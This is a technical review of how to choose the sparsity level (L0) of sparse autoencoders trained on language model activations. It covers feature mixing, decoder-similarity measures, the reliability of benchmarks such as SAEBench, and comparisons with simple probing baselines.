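Chanin and colleagues call this kind of mixing feature hedging. They first studied it in dictionaries with fewer latents than features, where it occurs for a similar reason. A latent that represents one feature can reduce the error by including part of a correlated feature that has no latent.

Hedging is easy to confuse with absorption. Absorption comes from the pressure to be sparse, requires one feature to imply the other, and gets worse in wider dictionaries, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error, requires only a correlation, and gets worse in narrower ones. Narrowing the dictionary to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. In the single-latent experiments, a stronger L1 penalty removed hedging between weakly and positively correlated features, but it didn't help when the correlation was negative or when one feature occurred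 only with the other.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now gets its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents' directions had moved along those of the new latents and subtracted the movement along random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders, though much less than a narrow dictionary did.

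This test may miss much of the damage from a low L0, so L0 may matter more than the result suggests. The test can detect only features that gain a latent when the dictionary grows, but in the 50-feature data, a low L0 caused mixing even though every feature could have its own latent from the start.

### Training with too many active latents

An L0 that is too high also gives wrong directions, but in a less regular way. The post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* uses 20 features, with a true L0 of about 5. One feature, f₀, is positively correlated with all the others. BatchTopK autoencoders with 20 latents learned the following:

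| L0 in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | f₀ mixed even more strongly into the other latents; those for the ten or so most common features unrecognisable |
| 4 | f₀ mixed into all the other latents, with no latent of its own |
| 5 | All 20 features correct |
| 6 | Some latents slightly wrong, with no systematic mixing |
| 8 | Most latents wrong, with no systematic mixing |

When L0 is too low, a particular wrong dictionary has the lowest loss, but when L0 is too high, several dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly and so have the same loss. Take two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, that never occur together, and an autoencoder that can use two latents per input. The correct directions reconstruct everything, but so do f₁ − 0.3f₂ and f₂ − 0.3f₁. For example, f₁ is about 1.10 times the first plus 0.33 times the second. Both latents are active on every input, and neither has the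 direction of a feature. At an L0 of 1, this dictionary would have a higher error than the correct one.

The post also tries combining two reconstruction errors, one with four active latents and one with eight. With equal weights, f₀ got its own latent but still leaked into others. When the error at eight latents had 20 times the weight, the autoencoder recovered all the features. The Multi-TopK loss of Gao and colleagues also combines two counts, but it gives the error at the higher count only an eighth of the weight of the error at the lower one. If the result on 20 features carried over to language models, that weighting would do little to prevent mixing. The trainer would also need to choose one count below the true L0 and one above it, as in this experiment.

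Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained autoencoders on the 50-feature data with an L0 that started too high or too low, changed linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, and then stayed there for the rest of training. Autoencoders that started too high recovered the correct features, but those that started too low kept mixed ones, even though they finished at the right L0. When the right L0 is uncertain, it is therefore safer to start high and decrease it, as Makhzani and Frey did for a different reason. The result also gives more reason to doubt that fine-tuning can repair a mixed dictionary.

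### A measure of mixing in the decoder

In a language model, nobody knows the true features and so nobody can check the directions against them. But if a low L0 mixes the same feature into many latents, the directions of those latents become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions:

c_dec = 2 / (m(m − 1)) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs with i < j

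Here m is the number of latents. If the true features are perpendicular and each latent matches one of them, c_dec is zero. If two latents also contain the same extra feature, with shares γᵢ and γⱼ, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ, or 0.09 when both shares are 0.3. A feature that leaks into 1,000 latents raises the similarity of nearly 500,000 pairs, so c_dec is well suited to detecting the damage seen at low L0. It is less sensitive to a latent that contains part of a feature found nowhere else in the dictionary, because that barely changes the latent's similarity to others.

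In the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the researchers squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, so that they overlapped. With only 25 latents, c_dec was lowest at about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features appear in an input on average. The correct L0 thus depends on the number of latents in the dictionary.

The procedure for a language model is as follows:

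1. Train autoencoders of the same width on the same activations at a range of L0 values, from clearly too low to clearly too high.
2. Compute c_dec for each. This takes only the decoder weights, with no labels or further data.
3. Plot c_dec against L0. At the low end, the curve should rise steeply.
4. Choose an L0 at the elbow, just before the steep rise begins.

A steep rise in c_dec as L0 falls, with everything else unchanged, is better evidence of mixing than a single value of c_dec. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b already have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017, and related features may overlap for good reasons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses decoder similarity to measure redundancy, where several latents represent the same thing, and a single value can't distinguish redundancy from mixing.

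### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They did three runs for each L0, each on 500 million tokens. They compared c_dec with sparse probing results on more than 100 tasks.

On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, much as in the artificial data. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat part. In both models, the elbow was near an L0 of 200, where probing also worked best. The procedure uses the elbow instead of the minimum because of the Gemma result.

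An earlier version of the paper used a different measure on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. It projects a batch of inputs onto all the decoder directions, sorts the results, and takes a value far enough down the list that it should be near zero if each latent represents a single feature. This measure was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250, where probing again peaked. The two decoder measures and probing, which uses labels, therefore give about the same L0 for this layer.

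Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the L0 values in common use are too low, because most of the publicly released autoencoders they checked have an L0 below 100. This is plausible for dictionaries of similar width on Gemma-2-2b but less certain for other models, since the experiments cover only a few layers of two small models.

Because the c_dec curve can be almost flat over a wide range, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec more for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum. It matches probing results imperfectly, especially at high L0. They also judge the elbow by its agreement with probing on the same few layers, so applying the rule to new models would be a stronger test. They suggest using both c_dec and probing where labelled tasks exist, but think c_dec is most useful where there are none, as with autoencoders for models trained on biological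 or chemical data.

The procedure still needs a full sweep of L0 values. In the earlier version, this meant training an autoencoder for layer 12 at every multiple of 10 up to 250, and at more widely spaced values up to 2,500. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's single-run search for L0 worked well on artificial data, but on language models its result depended heavily on the starting L0, the step limits and the search's own learning rate, so the trainer has to choose several settings instead of one.

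### One average for thousands of latents

JumpReLU autoencoders may need less exact tuning of the penalty weight. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the 50-feature data with Anthropic's recipe, a wide range of weights gave an L0 close to 11. One likely reason is that each feature in this data is either absent or has a strength near 1, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 keep nearly the same latents. Changing the weight then has little effect until the thresholds reach the strengths of real features. In a language model, where strengths probably vary much more, L0 may not settle as clearly near one value.

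JumpReLU's advantage at high L0 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b also appears in c_dec. In runs of a billion tokens, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of 250 to 300 for JumpReLU and about 200 for BatchTopK. Above those values, it rose much less for JumpReLU.

The BatchTopK decoders suggest why. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training inputs onto the decoder directions and plotted how often each value occurred. A narrow peak around zero is a good sign, because most latents should be unrelated to a given input. The peak was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but there was also a hump of projections above 10. They suspect that at 750 some latents had become cleaner while others had begun to mix features.

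If so, even the best average number of active latents is a compromise between latents, because BatchTopK uses the same cut-off for all of them. The histograms fit this explanation, but they don't show which latents improved or whether the cut-off was the cause.

### Whether language models have a true L0

All the artificial datasets so far have a clear number of features in every input. A language model's activation may instead contain a few strong features and a long tail of weaker ones, in which case the "true" number depends on how strong a feature must be to count. A reader of *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what to aim for if a model has almost infinitely many features, each rarer than the last. The reply was that width and L0 are separate problems, because even with infinitely many features, only a limited number should be active on any one input. This answers the question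 about rare features but leaves open how to count weak ones.

The *SynthSAEBench* data is more realistic, because its features overlap and some imply others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of about 25 seemed to suit most designs of autoencoder with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. This L0 is below the true average of 34, which is consistent with the finding that narrow dictionaries need a lower L0.

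The latents made errors at every L0. As L0 rose, they fired on more of the inputs that contained their features, but also on more of the inputs that didn't. On F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error, the best autoencoders reached about 0.88, while classifiers trained with labels reached 0.97. Making feature strengths vary more improved the learned directions but lowered the F1 scores, because weak features are hard to distinguish from interference. Choosing a good L0 therefore removes only one of several sources of error.

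The best L0 can also depend on what the latents are used for. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses TopK latents to control for differences between texts when estimating a causal effect. With 128 latents and k between 8 and 64, a smaller k generally gave more accurate estimates, while a larger k gave confidence intervals that contained the true effect more often. Someone who uses the latents only as inputs to another calculation may therefore do better to tune L0 for that calculation. The experiment didn't test whether latents matched features, so it doesn't contradict *Sparse but Wrong*.

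### Choosing by description length

An older proposal treats the choice as a problem of data compression. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending each activation to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. If each value takes B bits, the number of bits is at most about

L0 · (B + log₂ m)

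Lowering L0 shortens the message, but keeping the same reconstruction error with fewer active latents usually requires a wider dictionary, and identifying each active latent in a wider dictionary takes more bits. The best autoencoder has the shortest message at a given error.

For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, for which the formula gives 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The 25,000-latent autoencoder still has the shortest message, but its advantage over the extremely sparse dictionary is much smaller than they suggest.

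The method is to set a maximum error, train autoencoders with different widths and L0 values that all meet it, and choose the one with the shortest average message. The message length is calculated from how often each latent value occurs after rounding as coarsely as the error limit allows. On images of handwritten digits, the chosen autoencoder's latents resembled pen strokes. Latents in wider, sparser dictionaries looked like whole digits, while those in narrower, denser ones looked like small fragments.

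The criterion can also reject unnecessary combinations of features. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three latents always give a lower L0. But if A and B are independent, stating which latents are active takes 0.95 bits per input with three latents and 0.94 with two, so two is slightly better. If A and B occur together on 9% of inputs, three latents take 0.60 bits and two still take 0.94, so a separate latent for the combination is worthwhile.

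Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the criterion can't choose an L0 for a given width. It compares only autoencoders with nearly equal errors, and changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error. Someone who can train at only one width would have to use c_dec or a labelled test instead. Both methods also need many training runs.

Description length doesn't rule out mixing either. In the 50-feature data, the mixed dictionary reached an error of 2.73 with five active latents, and the correct dictionary would need about seven to match it. At 7 bits per value, the description would take roughly 63 bits with the mixed dictionary and 90 with the correct one, so picking the shorter description would mean picking the mixed dictionary. A stricter error limit would help, since no dictionary can reconstruct the data almost perfectly with too few active latents, but whoever trains the autoencoder has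 to know how strict to make it.

### Adaptive counts still need the right average

Most of the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* use BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, and the autoencoders still mixed features when the average was too low. Varying the number therefore doesn't remove the need to find the right average.

The same applies to predicted counts. AdaptiveK's average of 214 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b was within the range of 200 to 250 found for that layer, but this was because of the upper bound on k. Most of the *SoftSAE* comparisons used budgets of 160 or less, which may be too low for that layer. Top-AFA does set its own average, but that average can be very high. In one comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), it used about 1,184 active latents, while the target for the other designs was about 380.

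Varying the number of active latents between inputs may still help keep features separate once the average is right. According to the theorem, TopK should mix features whenever some inputs contain more than k of them. If k equals the true average of 11, inputs with 15 features get too few latents and inputs with 7 get too many. BatchTopK can give each input roughly the number it needs, and at an average of 11 it learned all 50 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to carry over to TopK but didn't test TopK separately. Training both methods on the same artificial data at the true average would show whether a fixed count causes mixing by itself.

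## Testing whether a dictionary can be relied on

A dictionary with a good average L0 may still be unsuited to a researcher's purpose. Most researchers start by reading the texts on which a latent is most active and giving the latent a label, such as "legal language". They can then describe a new token by listing the labels of its active latents.

A TopK autoencoder activates the same number of latents on every token. With k = 32, it activates 32 on the marker at the start of a sequence, where BatchTopK may activate only one, and a reader could mistake the 31 extra latents for concepts in the text. On a token with 60 concepts, the same TopK autoencoder leaves out at least 28.

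When the number of active latents varies between tokens, it is informative only if it varies with the content. In BatchTopK, the number depends partly on the size of the activation, and in AdaptiveK it depends on how hard the passage is to read. A token with 80 active latents therefore doesn't necessarily contain more concepts than one with 20.

Researchers also use latents as inputs to a classifier (probing) and to change a model's behavior (steering). To steer, they add a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation. Suppose a latent's direction is 0.95 parts "French" and 0.3 parts "food". Adding 10 units of it makes the text more French but also moves the activation 3 units towards food. Training with too low an average L0 produces mixed directions like this one, and changing the number of active latents afterwards doesn't repair them.

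Researchers trace circuits by following how latents in one layer influence latents in a later one. A token with 50 active latents in each of two layers has 2,500 possible links between them, and a token with 200 in each has 40,000. A low L0 makes the circuit much easier to read, but it also leaves more of the activation in the unlabeled reconstruction error.

### Six tests, with an example of each

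*SAEBench* tests for absorption with first letters, because the right answer is known for every token:

1. For each letter, a classifier learns to tell from the language model's activations whether a token starts with that letter. Its weights give a direction for, say, "starts with S".
2. The program finds the latent that best predicts the letter and adds further latents if they help enough. These are the main latents.
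3. On each test token that the classifier gets right, the program measures how much the main latents and the other active latents contribute along the letter's direction.
4. If the main latents contribute less than the activation contains, the token's score is the other latents' share of the total. Otherwise the score is zero.

Suppose that on "snake" the "starts with S" latent contributes 0.5 and a latent for snakes contributes 1.5. The token's score is then 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the dictionary's score is the average over all tokens. The published settings put no lower limit on the other latents' contributions, so some of the score may come from small accidental overlaps between directions.

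The second step also detects feature splitting, in which several narrower latents divide a concept between them. A small dictionary may have one latent for "starts with S", while a larger one has separate latents for capital and lowercase letters. The program adds a latent if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. If one latent scores 0.70, two together score 0.85 and three together score 0.86, the program counts two main latents. Splitting does less harm than absorption because the two latents together still cover the concept. With absorption, a latent may miss an arbitrary 5% of the words that start with S.

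Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. To detect French text, for example, it compares each latent's average value on French text with its average on other text, keeps the k latents with the largest differences, and trains a classifier on them. If one latent averages 2.0 on French text and 0.1 on other text, it can probably detect French well by itself. *SAEBench* uses 35 such tasks from five datasets, and a later version of the test uses 113 datasets.

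Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. All the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The program then sets the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80, while a classifier trained without the bias reaches 0.95. The score is (0.80 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.5, because removing the latents closed half the gap.

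Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing one concept leaves others alone. If zeroing the "attorney" latents lowers the accuracy of an attorney classifier by 0.25 and that of classifiers for other professions by 0.02, the score is 0.23. (The formula printed in *SAEBench* gives −0.23, so anyone implementing it has to reverse the sign.)

In automated scoring, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes an explanation, such as "mentions of snakes". A model then uses the explanation to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Ten of these are random, and most latents are inactive on most text. If the score is plain accuracy, a judge that always answered "inactive" would get about 0.71, so one *Gemma Scope* dictionary's average of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks. Still, *Gemma Scope* dictionaries scored well above individual neurons and principal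 components.

### How scores change with L0

*SAEBench* compares seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with L0 from 20 to 1,000 and three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The best L0 depended on the test:

| Test | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | High |
| Absorption | High |
| Changing one fact about an entity | High, above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | High, above 400 |
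| Sparse probing | Often moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal | Often moderate |
| Automated scoring | Often low |

*SAEBench* recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, although probing and decoder similarity agreed at about 200 on the same model. The lower recommendation partly reflects automated scores, which may favour low L0 for reasons unrelated to the quality of the directions.

Results on image models show how such a bias can arise. Jacquier and colleagues measured what share of a latent's activating images belong to its most common class. For plain TopK on a supervised vision transformer, the share fell from 24.4% at k = 32 to 6.5% at k = 128. But with 8,192 latents and k = 128, the average latent is active on 1.6% of images, while each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up only 0.1%. Even if a latent with that activation rate is active on every image in a class, those images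 make up only 6.4% of the images it is active on. At k = 32, the limit is 25.6%. The measured shares almost equal these limits, so the drop is little evidence that the latents at k = 128 are worse.

The same autoencoders' monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, fell from 0.346 to 0.155. For the image model CLIP, it fell only from 0.498 to 0.424. This score has no such simple limit, but a latent that is active on more images will probably be active on more varied ones.

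### What Matryoshka autoencoders gain and lose

The clearest difference between designs in *SAEBench* involves Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They divide the dictionary into nested groups, for example the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up the errors:

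L = ‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₄₀₉₆‖²

Like a Matryoshka autoencoder, HierarchicalTopK adds up several reconstructions, but it orders latents by how strongly they activate on each input, whereas a latent's place in the Matryoshka groups is fixed.

Suppose "starts with C" is one of the first 128 latents and "Canada" is number 3,000. The smallest group can't use the "Canada" latent, so it reconstructs the token "Canada" better if "starts with C" is active. This removes much of the incentive for absorption. But the early latents have to reconstruct whole activations almost alone, which isn't the best way to train them for use with the other 4,000. The smallest group is also a very narrow dictionary, so it may mix correlated features.

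On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best scores on five of the eight tests: absorption, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and changing single facts. At an L0 below 100, they came fifth of seven in reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. In the *SoftSAE* comparison, though, Matryoshka explained only about 0.01 less of the variance than TopK and usually had far less absorption, which is a good tradeoff for many purposes.

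Matryoshka autoencoders often lost their lead above an L0 of 200, and on Pythia-160M they had no clear advantage in spurious correlation removal. *SAEBench* attributes the Pythia result to the small model's weaker representations of the concepts tested. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every other design but hardly changed in Matryoshka autoencoders.

Reconstruction quality predicted the other scores poorly. Gated autoencoders reconstructed better than those trained with p-annealing but had more absorption. Plain ReLU autoencoders reconstructed worst, but at an L0 above 200 they gave the best results for classifiers limited to one latent.

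### How reliable the tests are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checks six of the tests in *SAEBench*, though not the one for absorption. One check ran each test five times on the same *Gemma Scope* dictionary with different random seeds, to find the smallest difference between two single scores that is unlikely to be noise. Another compared scores with how well 35 autoencoders had learned the known directions in *SynthSAEBench*:

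| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with known directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | Not tested |
| Automated scoring | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not possible |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
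| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

(The artificial probing tasks used single features that the dictionary was wide enough to include.)

Targeted probe perturbation is less reliable than this table suggests. Its score correlated more strongly with dictionary quality (0.71) on features that the dictionary was too narrow to include than on features it did include, although there should have been no correlation on the missing features. With 10 latents, the correlation on included features was about zero. Spurious correlation removal with 10 latents gave a dictionary made from the true features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. With 500 latents, both scores fell during training on Gemma-2-2B, which would mean that more training made a dictionary worse.

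The paper recommends dropping both tests. Without them, Matryoshka's lead in *SAEBench* still has reasonable support, mainly from absorption, sparse probing and changing single facts. AdaptiveK's and SoftSAE's results on removing false associations are weak evidence because they come from spurious correlation removal, one of the two tests.

Similar dictionaries are hard to tell apart even with the better tests. The paper compares four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three training runs each. On several tests, a different variant scored best in each set of runs. Sparse probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test other than reconstruction. But on artificial data, probing with 16 latents reached an accuracy above 0.99 for nearly every autoencoder, including those with much worse directions than the best.

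A high score may also have little to do with what the language model has learned. *SAEBench* compares TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-1B to ones trained on the same network with random weights. The random network's dictionary scored higher on targeted probe perturbation and only slightly lower on automated scoring, though it did much worse on sparse probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also cites Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that dictionaries with random features matched trained ones on automated scoring, sparse probing and causal editing. A user therefore needs a random baseline before treating a good score as evidence of real features.

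### Comparing designs on known features

*SynthSAEBench* avoids some of these problems because its features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged their five designs by the F1 score and by a measure of direction, which pairs each latent with a different feature and averages how closely the two match. The designs compared as follows:

| Design | Explained variance | Directions and F1 |
|---|---|---|
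| Matryoshka | Low | Best |
| JumpReLU | Middle | Middle |
| BatchTopK | Middle | Middle |
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Low | Poor |

JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly the same F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25, which suggests that the choice between them matters less than tuning either one well. Choosing by reconstruction is risky, because matching pursuit's explained variance rose when the features overlapped more, while its directions and F1 scores got worse.

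The ranking mostly stayed the same when the data changed, including when correlations were stronger and the hierarchy was deeper. But the L1 design learned the best directions when the strength of each feature varied greatly. At an L0 of 15, Matryoshka autoencoders had many latents that almost never fired. A separate auxiliary loss for each nested group reduced the number of these latents but didn't eliminate them.

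Two thirds of the features in *SynthSAEBench* belong to hierarchies, which Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to handle. These autoencoders might have a smaller lead on data without hierarchies. But *SAEBench* found a similar pattern on Gemma-2-2B, so the result is probably not just a product of the artificial data.

A latent can have the right direction and still be useless for detecting its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a small network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. Some features form pairs that point in opposite directions. If feature A has direction d and feature B has direction −d, a latent with direction −d fires for B and never for A. A measure that ignores the sign still counts that latent as a perfect match for A.

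In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched features had a latent that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. Such a latent can't be used to monitor the feature, but it may still work for steering. If the feature's direction is d and the latent's is −d, subtracting the latent's direction from an activation adds d. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published GPT-2 dictionary. Seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents didn't respond to its concept. That sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is in real dictionaries.

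The same experiment shows a simple case of an L0 that is too high. Each input contains only 1.6 features on average. TopK found all 22 features at k = 4 but only 11% of them at k = 13, although its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower at k = 13. The activations have only eight dimensions, so they are easy to reconstruct from 13 latents, whatever directions the latents have.

### Latents against simpler methods

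All these tests compare dictionaries with one another, but someone with a practical task wants to know whether using a dictionary is better than not using one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly with *Gemma Scope* autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B. They trained classifiers on up to 128 latents and compared them with five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, that use the language model's activations directly.

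The best method for each dataset was chosen on validation data and then measured on test data. When the options included latent-based classifiers, they were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average result was slightly worse than without them. Latents didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

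Latents often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The latent covered only part of the concept, even though its label looked right.

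Kantamneni and colleagues found problems in two datasets by reading latents. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences and helped them find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Another responded to punctuation and helped them find that, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. But logistic regression revealed both problems too. Latents may be more convenient for finding such problems, since published dictionaries often come with labels for their latents.

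The comparison also depends on how strong the baseline is. Classifiers that used the highest value of each latent across a whole text beat ordinary classifiers on 19.6% of datasets. When the ordinary classifiers could also combine information from several tokens, that share fell to 8.7%.

The evidence on steering is also discouraging. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Wu, Arora and colleagues found in *AxBench* (2025) that steering with latents worked less well than either prompting the model or adding the difference between the average activations of texts with and without a concept. A 2025 report by Google DeepMind described similar problems on a safety-related probing task and said the team was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

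The steering problem may come partly from the choice of latent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov make this claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, which *CE-Bench* (2025) cites. A latent that is active on texts about a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept.

### Whether a wrong L0 explains the poor results

Results like these could occur if L0 is too low in most published dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 gave better classifiers at a given width. The dictionary they used to test changes in the data had an L0 of 114, which may be too low, although nobody knows the best value for that layer of Gemma-2-9B.

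However, a wrong L0 is unlikely to explain most of the probing results. Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest available L0 at each of three widths for their main comparisons, and latents still performed worse. A higher L0 also preserves more of the original activation, so it can improve a classifier without making any single latent cleaner. A classifier that combines 128 latents can also partly undo mixing.

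*SynthSAEBench* gives more direct evidence, because the latents' F1 scores stayed well below those of supervised classifiers at every L0 tested. All the features in that data are simple directions, so the gap can't come from more complicated representations. The dictionaries had only a quarter as many latents as the data had features, which probably explains part of the gap.

Steering may be more sensitive to L0 because it often uses a single direction and has no classifier to correct for mixing. To test this, researchers could train dictionaries of the same width at L0 values of 50, 100, 200 and 400, choose latents from each by the same rule, and compare steering with prompting again. If steering improved sharply near the L0 where decoder similarity levels off, a wrong L0 would be a good explanation for the earlier failures.

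### A checklist for choosing a published dictionary

1. **Measure L0 on the text you plan to study.** The published figure may not hold for other text. Leave out the marker at the start of each sequence, as *SAEBench* does, because some autoencoders never saw it in training.

2. **Look at the spread of L0 across tokens.** Compare the counts for the sparsest tenth of tokens, the middle and the densest tenth, and read some examples from each. If high counts occur mainly on large activations and not on richer text, don't treat the count as a measure of content. With TopK the count is constant, so look for tokens with unusually high reconstruction error instead.

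3. **Count the dead and very frequent latents.** A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens needs a sample of about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing. Check latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens by hand before using them in an explanation.

4. **Compare at least two sparsity levels.** Use dictionaries of the same width, from the same layer and site. If the latent you care about has a close match at both levels, with a similar direction and similar examples, your conclusion probably doesn't depend on L0. If it has no match, try a higher L0 before trusting it. When comparing benchmark scores, ignore differences smaller than the test's noise.

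5. **Test the latent on your own concept.** Check that it fires on varied examples, including other languages or formats if they matter, and stays silent on similar texts without the concept. Then train a logistic regression on the same examples. If the regression does better and you only need to detect the concept, use the regression.
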